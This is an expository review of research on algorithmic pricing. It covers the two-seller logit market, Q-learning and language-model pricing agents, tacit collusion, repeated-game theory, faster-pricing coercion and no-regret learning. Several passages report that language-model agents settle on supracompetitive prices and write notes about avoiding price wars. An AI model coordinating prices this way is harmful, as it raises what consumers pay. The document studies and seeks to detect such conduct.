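# How learning agents in shared markets exploit and coordinate on each other's predictable reactions

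## Reaction, anticipation and collusion in a shared market

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, usually from data on sales, costs and competitors. Hotels and airlines have used it for decades, and petrol stations and online sellers have since adopted it. Similar software decides what to buy and sell in financial markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Some of these programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others are learning agents, which change their behaviour based on the results of their earlier actions.

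A learning agent that is the only seller in a market just has to learn how buyers respond to its price. When a second learning agent enters the market, the first agent's profit also depends on the rival's price, which depends on what the rival has learned from the first agent's earlier prices. Economists describe how each agent responds with a reaction function, the rule that gives its next action for each action of its rivals. A seller that can predict a rival's reactions may keep its price high because the rival will follow, or it may exploit a rival whose rule is easy to manipulate. Successive reactions can also move prices far from where they started.

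### The two-seller logit market

Much of the research on this subject uses one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues' experiments made standard. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. They set prices at the same moment, see the result, and repeat this for many periods. Each product has a score that rises with its quality and falls with its price, and a seller's share of buyers is its own score divided by the sum of three scores: its own, its rival's, and that of buying nothing. In symbols, seller 1 sells

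$$q_1=\frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, $a$ is quality, $a_0$ is the value of the outside option (buying nothing) and $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. This is the logit demand formula. The usual values are $a=2$, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$, with a unit cost of 1, so seller 1's profit per period is $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. A smaller $\mu$ would make buyers quicker to switch to the cheaper product.

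Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains in the current period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. A small price rise earns more on every sale but drives some buyers away, and the best price is where the two effects cancel. For a seller acting alone, with $s$ its share of buyers, that point is

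$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-s}$$

A single owner of both products loses a sale only when a buyer leaves the market, not when a buyer switches between the products, so $1-s$ becomes $1-2s$ and the best price is higher. The two equations give a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. By the profit formula, each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

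The monopoly price is unstable because either seller can gain in the short run by undercutting it. If one seller stays at 1.93 and the other drops to about 1.66, the formula implies that the price-cutter earns 0.412 for that period and its rival earns 0.200. Any price above the competitive level is called supracompetitive, whatever caused it. The puzzle in this market is why two profit-seeking programs would forgo the extra 0.075 from undercutting.

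Researchers measure how far prices have risen with a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is 0.223 and $\pi^M$ is 0.337. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

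| Price both sellers charge | Share of buyers per seller | Share who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.201 | −0.19 |

The last row shows how the index can be misread. It normally lies between 0 and 1, but it turns negative both when prices fall below the competitive level and when they rise so high that most buyers leave. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore reports a second index based on prices. Garra, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use only a price index. At a price of 1.70, the price index is 0.50 and the profit index is higher, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly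 price.

### How a learning agent chooses a price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that stores an estimate of the long-run payoff for each action in each situation, or state. In the standard version of the market, Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are therefore 225 states, and the table holds 3,375 estimates of present and future profit, one for each price in each state.

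In each period the program finds the row for last period's prices and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random instead, to gather information. The market returns a profit $\pi$ and a new state $s'$, and the program then revises the one cell it used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, commonly 0.15, sets the weight on new information. The discount factor $\delta$, 0.95 in the standard set-up, values profit one period ahead at 95 per cent of profit now. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the next row is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04. Each visit changes a cell only slightly, so learning takes a very long time. The share of random choices also falls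 slowly, from 100 per cent at the start to about 2 per cent after a million periods at a rate the researchers often used.

The table does not describe the rival's strategy; the rival affects it only through the program's profit and the next state. Q-learning was designed for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules, where it converges to the best policy under certain conditions. A rival that is also learning keeps changing those rules. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is then no general guarantee that the two programs' strategies will converge, or that they will be good replies to each other if they do.

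Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed language models in this same market. Each period, each seller's model receives a prompt with its goal (maximise long-run profit), the unit cost, a price ceiling, a record of the last 100 periods, and the notes it wrote one period earlier. The record covers both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profit. The prompt never includes the demand formula. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. Its internal weights do not change during the game, so it learns only by rereading its own history. Lee uses a shorter prompt, with 20 periods of history and a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each. Because the models are already trained on large collections of text, a few hundred periods are enough, whereas Q-learning sellers often need several hundred thousand.

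### Three degrees of anticipation

Learning agents differ in how much of a rival's behaviour they take into account, and much of the disagreement about pricing algorithms comes from this difference.

The simplest agents react to past outcomes. Such an agent might keep a running average of what each price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged, and shift towards the price with the highest average. If the rival has been charging 1.93, the highest average belongs to 1.66, so the agent cuts its price. It does not consider how the rival will respond to the cut. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that prices went to the competitive level when two well-known algorithms of this kind ran in the logit market.

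Planning for a rival's likely response takes more than reacting to its past prices. A Q-learning seller that conditions on last period's prices does this in a rudimentary way, through the $\delta\max Q(s',p')$ term in its update. If price cuts have tended to lead to states in which the rival also charges little, the low estimates for those states pull down the estimate for cutting. Nisan and Zerah distinguish the Q-learner by its ability to pass up a gain today because of the state that follows it. A Q-learner with $\delta=0$ gives the future no weight, and one with no memory of past prices cannot make its price depend on what the rival just did. Language models can plan in words, and the agents studied by Fish and colleagues wrote notes about avoiding price wars. Lee treats such notes only as description, since a model's stated reasoning need not match the computation that produced its price.

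A planner still takes the rival's way of responding as given, while an agent using opponent shaping chooses actions for their effect on what the rival will learn. A shaping seller might accept poor profits for a while so that its rival profits from high prices and learns to value them more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes an unchanging environment, while shaping methods assume that the other players are learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides the methods into two families. The first, which began with LOLA, includes the rival's next update in the agent's own learning rule. This requires knowing how the rival learns, and it captures only the immediate effect. The second, which includes M-FOS, treats the rival's whole course of learning as the game. The agent plays many episodes,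 with the rival updating between them, and learns which actions steer those updates to its advantage.

### Tacit collusion, explicit collusion and high prices without either

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as sellers' use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price and punish it for departing from that price. In his simplest example, a seller charges a high price as long as everyone has done so, and switches permanently to the competitive price if anyone undercuts. Explicit collusion also involves an agreement, which in practice nearly always means that the firms communicated. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the Topkins case, in which people selling posters on Amazon committed this established offence by agreeing on prices and then writing code to make their pricing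 software apply them. In tacit collusion there is no agreement, and high prices persist because each seller expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Competition law is concerned with agreements, so it generally does not reach tacit collusion.

Prices can also be high without any expected retaliation to support them. Harrington's example is a price floor that firms have persuaded a government to impose. Among learning agents, a seller that estimates demand as though it had no rivals can conclude that buyers care less about price than they do, and so charge too much. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, distinguish this error from another case, often called "spurious" collusion, in which Q-learning sellers with no memory drift into high prices together although neither can punish the other. In an early simulation by Waltman and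 Kaymak, sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and held output back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, conditions under which punishment cannot work. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

Calvano and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices matters even if buyers pay the same, because firms would soon drop software that grossly fails to optimise, whereas high prices that are each seller's best reply could last. *Learning to Charge More* casts some doubt on the first half of that argument. It proves that Q-learning sellers can, with positive probability, lock into supracompetitive prices permanently without punishment, and it warns that a test for punishment could miss such prices. Researchers also disagree about which case the standard simulations belong to. Calvano and colleagues attribute their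 high prices to learned punishment, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduce the prices and reject that explanation.

Usage in the literature is looser than these distinctions. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. A finding of "collusion" in that sense does not establish whether a seller would have lost by cutting its price.

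### Stable prices, unstable prices and the evidence on both

Agents' reactions to each other can produce destabilising feedback as well as stable high prices. In positive feedback, a price move causes trades or price changes that push the price further the same way. Whether this does damage depends on how strongly each agent reacts. In the logit market, suppose each seller picks its best price for the current period given the rival's last one. Near the competitive price, if one seller cuts its price by 0.10, the other cuts by about 0.04, the first responds with a cut of less than 0.02, and so on until the disturbance dies out. The disturbance does not die out if both sellers always price just below each other. They drive prices down until one gives up and jumps back to a high price, and the descent begins again. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple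 Rule-Based Pricing*, find this pattern, known as an Edgeworth price cycle, when pricing algorithms compete over products that differ little. In a financial market, the feedback can run through orders, as when a falling price triggers programs that sell when prices fall, and their sales push it lower.

Prices can be unstable and still high. In Lee's four-seller version of the market, when all the sellers ran a small GPT model, their prices drifted above the monopoly price and never settled. Instability can also be mild. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, over a third of sessions ended in a repeating cycle instead of a constant price, most often one that alternated between two positions.

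Several kinds of evidence bear on these outcomes, each with different strengths. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of backward-looking learners ends up close to the competitive price in the logit market, but that class excludes Q-learning, so the theorem does not apply to the best-known simulations. Simulations can handle algorithms that are too complex for proofs, and the experimenter knows the competitive price exactly, but the results may depend on the algorithm and settings chosen. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that most studies rely on a single simple algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes in its review that researchers also tend to judge Q-learning only after it has finished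 learning, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that the usual test pits each agent against the same partner it trained with. Such a test cannot show whether an agent would use the same strategy in another market or only with that partner.

Laboratory experiments keep the known benchmarks but replace the simple algorithm with a person or a language model. With a language model, the experimenter can also rewind a run to an earlier period, change the model's notes and compare the prices that follow. Fish and colleagues used this method to test whether notes expressing worry about price wars lead to higher prices, which nobody can do with a human manager. But their results also changed when a few words of the prompt were changed, so an experiment on one model and one prompt is a weak basis for predictions about other models or prompts.

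Only field data can show what happens to the prices real customers pay. But researchers seldom see sellers' costs or software, which firms keep confidential, so they have to estimate the competitive price, which is known in a simulation. Deng and colleagues add that no clear standard exists for detecting algorithmic collusion in a real market. Court files can supply some of the missing evidence, since an investigation may uncover messages and code that outside researchers would not get. But they are a poor guide to how common tacit collusion is, because cases are built around agreements, and prosecutors would have little basis for a case against two programs that raised prices without one.

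## Theory of repeated pricing: why expected retaliation keeps prices high

If two sellers in the logit market met only once, each would undercut the monopoly price for the extra 0.075 in profit. Sellers that meet repeatedly must also consider how a cut would affect their later profits. The theory of repeated games shows when the later loss outweighs the immediate gain.

### The critical discount factor

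Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price under the threat in Harrington's example, a permanent switch to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. As in the collusion index, $\pi^M$ and $\pi^N$ are a seller's monopoly and competitive profits. Write $\pi^D$ for its profit in the period when it makes its best price cut. With a discount factor of $\delta$, a seller that never cuts earns $\pi^M$ in every period, which is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ today. A seller that cuts earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ from then on. Holding the price is at least as good if

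$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ \pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives the critical discount factor $\delta^*$, the lowest weight on the future at which the monopoly price holds:

$$\delta\ \ge\ \delta^*=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

The retaliation is credible because once both sellers charge the competitive price, neither gains by changing its own price. For two sellers, the threshold is (0.4120 − 0.3375) / (0.4120 − 0.2229), or about 0.39.

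Lee uses the same market with four sellers. Each earns 0.0815 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.05. In Lee's example, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. A smaller cut, to about 1.6, earns more, 0.355. The threshold is therefore (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56.

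| Sellers | Price all charge | Profit at that price | Profit from best cut | Competitive profit | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.321 | 0.223 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.244 | 0.507 | 0.223 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.082 | 0.56 |

More sellers make collusion harder because a price-cutter has more rivals to take buyers from. With two sellers, the most profitable price cut raises a seller's share of buyers from 36 to 62 per cent and its profit by 0.075. With four, it raises the seller's share from 19 to 59 per cent and its profit by 0.154, about twice as much. But if rivals retaliate by returning to the competitive price, the seller loses about the same amount in both cases, 0.115 per period with two sellers and 0.120 with four.

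The discount factor of 0.95 common in simulations is well above the threshold in both markets, and the sellers do not need permanent retaliation to deter price cuts. With two sellers, one period at the competitive price costs the price-cutter 0.95 × 0.115, or 0.109, which exceeds its gain. With four sellers, two periods are enough to outweigh the gain.

Impatience is also unlikely to prevent high prices in practice. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a discount factor of 0.39 corresponds to a wait of about 19 years. A "period" here is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond, which pricing software shortens to days or minutes. High prices do depend on rivals seeing the cut and on there being no known last period. If both sellers knew which period was the last, they would undercut in it. They would then have nothing to protect in the period before, so they would undercut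 in that one too, and so on back to the first. Lee therefore tells the language models in the prompt that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The monopoly price is only one of many prices that retaliation can support. By the folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. With the simple punishment used above, that means any outcome in which every seller earns more than its competitive profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, two sellers in the logit market could hold the price at 1.70, at 1.93, or even at 2.30, where both would earn more if they lowered it together. Outcomes that favour one seller are also possible, as is the competitive price in every period.

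The theorem shows that when the discount factor is above the threshold, a high price can persist once each seller expects the others to retaliate. It does not explain how sellers come to expect retaliation or why they would settle on one price out of so many, so it does not predict what learning agents will do or how likely tacit collusion is.

### Algorithms as commitments

Some economists have tried to narrow the range of outcomes by considering how firms use pricing software. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) points out that software typically changes prices many times before anyone changes its instructions. A firm that installs a program is therefore committed for a while to a reaction function, whereas a manager would choose one price at a time.

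Committing to an algorithm does not by itself determine the outcome. In the laboratory experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants choose a complete algorithm from a fixed menu and cannot revise it during play. This reduces the repeated game to a single choice of algorithm by each participant, but that game still has several kinds of equilibrium. The order of moves matters more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that when one seller can commit to any algorithm and the other then responds, prices end up above the competitive level. The first seller's best algorithm contains an explicit threat, although the paper mainly studies algorithms that raise prices without one.

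In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) lets sellers revise their algorithms at random times. In his introductory two-day example, two sellers each earn 2 per day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Seller 1's program starts low and then plays tit-for-tat, copying its rival's last price. Seller 2 chooses on the first day, knowing that seller 1 will replace its program overnight with probability $m$.

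If seller 2 charges the low price on day one, it earns at most $1+(1-m)\cdot 1+m\cdot 3=2+2m$ over the two days. If it charges the high price on day one and the low price on day two, it earns at least $0+(1-m)\cdot 3+m\cdot 1=3-2m$, which is more whenever $m$ is below one quarter. Seller 2 raises its price on day one so that the copying program will charge the high price on day two and can be undercut. Seller 1 still gains from using tit-for-tat because it undercuts seller 2 on day one, so it can expect more than the 2 it would earn from two days of competitive pricing.

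In Salcedo's full model, customers arrive at random and an algorithm can respond to the whole history of prices. A seller can choose an algorithm that charges close to the monopoly price until its rival deviates, and then punishes the rival. When the rival can revise its own algorithm, the first seller's will probably stay in place for many more customers, so the rival's best reply is not to deviate. Salcedo proves that if customers arrive often and revisions are rare enough, then in every equilibrium joint profits come close to the monopoly level, with high probability, once both sellers have had a chance to revise.

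The weak point of Salcedo's result is the condition that firms revise their software rarely enough. *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) quantifies this condition with an effective discount factor $\beta$, the weight a seller puts on what happens after the next revision. The result holds as $\beta$ approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $\beta=0.5$ means that a firm revises its software about once in 20 years, and $\beta=0.1$ means once in 180 years. A firm that revises five times a year has a $\beta$ of about 0.99.

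Lamba and Zhuk first set out their own model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022). It works at any $\beta$ but uses simpler algorithms. Each algorithm sets its price based only on the rival's current price and responds almost instantly, so only the prices at which two algorithms settle affect profit. Sellers revise their algorithms one at a time. The seller whose turn it is first tries a few prices to learn its rival's algorithm, then responds to that algorithm, ignoring earlier history. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect.

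With two prices, competitive and monopoly, only four programs exist: always competitive, always monopoly, tit-for-tat, and the reverse of tit-for-tat. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B loses nothing by choosing tit-for-tat, since both prices stay competitive while A's program runs. When A next revises its program, it knows B will match its price, so it also chooses tit-for-tat and starts at the monopoly price. B can foresee this, so tit-for-tat is a better reply than always charging the competitive price. The competitive outcome is therefore no longer an equilibrium, although it always is in the ordinary repeated game.

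When two sellers choose between a monopoly price and a competitive price, the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome if a seller gains less by undercutting than the undercut seller loses relative to its profit when both charge the competitive price. The logit market meets this condition. Undercutting gains a seller about 0.03, while the undercut seller earns 0.118, which is 0.105 less than its competitive profit. For other profit functions, the sellers may instead take turns undercutting each other. With more than two prices, the result is weaker: both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

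Lamba and Zhuk's claim that some collusion is inevitable depends on the assumption that sellers ignore history. When they let replies depend on past choices, the folk theorem applies again. In a numerical example with Salcedo's payoffs, only the monopoly outcome survives at $\beta=0.4$, but a wide range of outcomes survives at 0.85, including permanent competitive pricing. They argue that sellers could sustain the competitive outcome only through bizarre expectations, such as a sequence in which they choose "always competitive" 13 times in a row before switching. This is a reasonable but unproven judgement about how firms behave. Their theorem for many prices also excludes price cycles, which Wang and colleagues found among simple pricing rules.

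### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

A difference in speed can raise prices even if nobody threatens anyone. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, developed this theory after finding that some large online retailers repriced allergy medicines within the hour and others once a week. In their model, seller 1 sets a price for a whole period, and seller 2 can change its price during the period. Seller 2 always charges whatever earns it the most in the short run, given seller 1's price. Write $R_2(p_1)$ for that best reply, and $w$ for the weight of the part of the period that remains once seller 2 has responded. Seller 1 then chooses its price to maximise

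$$(1-w)\,\pi_1(p_1,p_2)+w\,\pi_1(p_1,R_2(p_1))$$

At $w=0$ the sellers are equally fast and charge the competitive price. As $w$ rises, seller 1 has less reason to cut its price, because seller 2 will cut its own before seller 1 has won many customers. In the paper's example, costs are zero and each seller's sales are $1 - p + r$, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is its rival's. When the sellers are equally fast, both charge 1.00 and earn 1.00. If seller 2 can respond instantly, seller 1 charges 1.50 and earns 1.125, while seller 2 charges 1.25 and earns 1.56.

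In the logit market, the same calculation with an instant response gives prices of about 1.64 for the slow seller and 1.55 for the fast one, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The collusion index is about 0.38, even though neither seller would retaliate. Both sellers gain from the difference in speed, so the slow one has a reason not to catch up. In an example where the faster seller can reprice twice as often, the slower one would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to avoid matching that speed. If both sellers instead commit to rules that respond to each other's prices, Brown and MacKay show that competitive prices are again not an equilibrium, and that simple linear rules can support even the monopoly price.

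Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a fast seller that can commit to a pricing program across periods. The slow seller cares only about its profit in the current period, which rules out ordinary collusion. The fast seller picks a target price for each seller, choosing the pair that earns it the most among those the slow seller will accept. Its program charges its own target as long as the slow seller charges the target set for it, and otherwise switches to the fast seller's short-run best reply. The results below come from a linear-demand example in which the fast seller responds instantly and is fully committed to its program.

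| Fast seller's advantage | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Joint monopoly, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slow seller accepts a price of 2.15 because it earns 0.76 there, the same as at its best alternative price, 1.14. The fast seller sets this target above the monopoly price to drive its rival's customers to its own product, and consumers end up worse off than under a cartel. Commitment matters because, with its rival at 2.15, the fast seller is tempted to cut its own price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44. A rival that expected this cut would not charge 2.15. Extra competitors weaken the effect slowly, and with ten slow rivals prices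 are still 18 per cent above the competitive level.

### Whether a rival can read the algorithm

A rival that cannot see a firm's code has to infer the firm's pricing rule from its prices. Lamba and Zhuk argue that this costs little, because the rival can try each possible price once and record the response, and the profit it loses shrinks towards zero as response times get shorter. If there were 15 possible prices and the firm's program responded every minute, the rival would know the whole rule in 15 minutes.

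This works only for a program that responds to nothing but its rival's current price. A rival probing the standard Q-learning seller would face 225 situations instead of 15, and the responses would change as that seller learned. Lamba and Zhuk acknowledge that a program with memory may take longer to decipher or may never be fully deciphered. Probing can also be risky, since one experimental price cut may set off a permanent punishment. Salcedo's proof relies on a program of this kind and assumes that sellers can discover their rivals' algorithms over time. His conclusion is therefore weakened the most if they cannot.

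In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, the slow seller needs only to expect that its rival will undercut it, which it can learn from past price changes. It needs to know far more under the coercive program. In the example above, the slow seller earns 0.76 at exactly 2.15, but at 2.14 the fast seller cuts its price to 1.38 and the slow seller earns only about 0.18. A slow seller that adjusted its price in small steps would settle near 1.14 and have no reason to look for a better price a whole unit higher. The fast seller would therefore have to reveal the target price somehow.

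Brown and MacKay deal with this by replacing the sudden punishment with a gradual one. The fast seller charges a fixed fraction of its rival's price, and the rival doesn't know about the pricing program. The rival sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction last raised its profit. The fast seller quickly follows each change, so the rival gains few customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

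In the same linear market, the learner settles at a price of 1.73 against an instant linear rule, whereas two sellers that both learned in this way and set prices simultaneously would settle at 1.00. In a simulation with a smaller speed advantage, a learner that started below the competitive price reached its higher resting price in about 20 periods. The fast seller has to know demand well enough to choose the right fraction and keep the rule fixed while its rival learns, but it does not need the rival to read its program. The proof of convergence covers only linear demand and a learner that takes small enough steps.

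## Theory of learning: which algorithms collude and which can be exploited

The theory of repeated games describes which outcomes sellers could sustain if they chose their algorithms well. Learning theory studies what outcomes a given algorithm leads to, and whether a rival that understands the algorithm can exploit it. The usual measure is regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by following the best rule, in hindsight, from a fixed set. Whether a learner can collude or be exploited depends largely on which kind of regret it avoids.

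### External regret and swap regret

External regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. If the seller charges $p_t$ in period $t$, its rival charges $r_t$ and the seller's profit is $u(p_t,r_t)$, its external regret per period is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p,r_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,r_t)\right]$$

Swap regret is a stricter test. It takes each price the seller used, looks only at the periods in which the seller charged it, and finds the best replacement for those periods:

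$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(f(p_t),r_t)-u(p_t,r_t)\right]$$

Here $f$ is any rule that replaces each price with another. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does.

A simplified logit market shows the difference. Costs are zero and every buyer buys from one of the two sellers, so seller 1's share is $1/(1+e^{p_1-p_2})$ and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten periods and 30 in an eleventh.

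| Seller 1's prices, with its rival's unchanged | Profit in the ten periods | Profit in the eleventh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices (3, then 30) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Best single price (26.75) | 0.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Best replacement for each price (2.56, then 26.75) | 15.6 | 25.8 | 41.3 |

No single price would have earned the seller more than the prices it chose. At a low price, it would have missed the high profit available in the one lucrative period, and at a high price it would have sold almost nothing in the other ten. The seller therefore has no external regret, but its swap regret is about 1.03 per period.

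Nisan and Zerah use this pattern to prove that external-regret minimisers can collude. For any target above the competitive price, they construct a mixture of two prices, both at or above the target, that leaves neither seller with external regret. An earlier result in learning theory shows that, for any such mixture, some pair of no-external-regret algorithms will produce it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) give another example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. They add that prices cannot stay supracompetitive if both sellers have vanishing swap regret.

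Nisan and Zerah prove the theorem for a market that buyers cannot leave, whereas a seller charging 30 in the standard logit market would sell nothing. The theorem shows only that some algorithms of this kind collude, and the two common ones they simulated did not.

### Learners that follow average profits

One of those algorithms is multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights. With profits scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it gives each price a weight of $(1+\varepsilon)$ raised to the total profit that price would have earned so far, and picks prices at random in proportion to their weights. If $\varepsilon=1$ and the only two prices would have earned 3 and 1, their weights are 8 and 2, and the algorithm picks the first price 80 per cent of the time.

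Randomness keeps rivals from predicting a learner's next price. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a learner that always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far is easy to beat. An opponent that can predict each choice gives that choice a payoff of 0 and every other option a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, while sticking with some single option would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

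With a well-chosen $\varepsilon$, exponential weights keeps regret per period below $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ times the maximum profit, where $k$ is the number of prices and $T$ is the number of periods. For 15 prices and 10,000 periods, that is 3.3 per cent of the maximum profit. The bound assumes that the seller can work out what every price would have earned. A seller that sees only the profit from the price it charged has to experiment, and the corresponding bound in Hartline's review is about 17 per cent.

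Exponential weights is one of the mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) state the condition in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* using a small number $\gamma$ that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If one action's cumulative payoff trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most $\gamma$.

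### Domination-avoiding sellers

Nisan and Zerah wanted a weaker condition that would still rule out collusion. Their condition depends on how often one action beat another, not by how much. An action $a$ is $\delta$-empirically dominated if some other action $a'$ has earned strictly more in all but a share $\delta$ of past periods. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is some $\delta>0$ such that, in the long run, it plays $\delta$-empirically dominated actions in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of periods, whatever its opponents do.

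Mean-based learners are domination-avoiding in any game with finitely many actions, because an action that almost always does worse than another also has a lower average payoff. Algorithms that minimise swap regret are domination-avoiding too, as is exponential weights with a declining learning rate, although it is not mean-based. An agent that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of prices in the previous period, is still domination-avoiding, so memory of past prices is not enough for collusion.

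The proof that these agents compete works by repeatedly eliminating prices. Suppose neither seller in the standard logit market can charge more than the monopoly price of 1.93. The best reply to 1.93 is 1.66, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. A price above 1.66 therefore earns less than 1.66 does, whatever the rival charges, and both sellers learn to avoid such prices. Once they do, the best reply to the highest remaining price is 1.55, so any price above 1.55 earns less than 1.55 does in nearly every period. The ceiling then falls to 1.51, 1.49, 1.48 and finally 1.47. A similar process removes prices that are too low.

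On a grid of prices, elimination stops within two steps of the competitive price, so a finer grid gives a tighter guarantee. With the standard 15-price grid, whose steps are about 0.04, the theorem allows prices up to roughly 1.55, where the collusion index is 0.27.

The theorem also describes only the long run. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* bounds the time two mean-based sellers take to reach competitive prices in a market where the cheaper one wins every buyer. The bound contains the factor $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, this factor is about $10^{78}$. Actual learning can be much faster, but the proof does not guarantee competitive prices within any useful time.

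Firms may also choose to make the transition slow. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose programs always end at the low price. Each firm chooses only how fast its program learns. In the paper's example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. A firm that undercuts earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Charging the low price therefore earns a firm 1 more when its rival's price is high and 2 more when its rival's price is low, so as one program moves towards the low price, the other moves towards it faster. If both programs start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price and the rival's program learns at rate 1, a firm's most profitable rate is about 0.91, because learning faster would shorten the profitable period.

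The logit market has the same structure if sellers choose between prices of 1.47 and 1.93, because a seller gains less by undercutting than it loses by being undercut. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that each seller would always want to learn faster if the gain were larger against a high-price rival.

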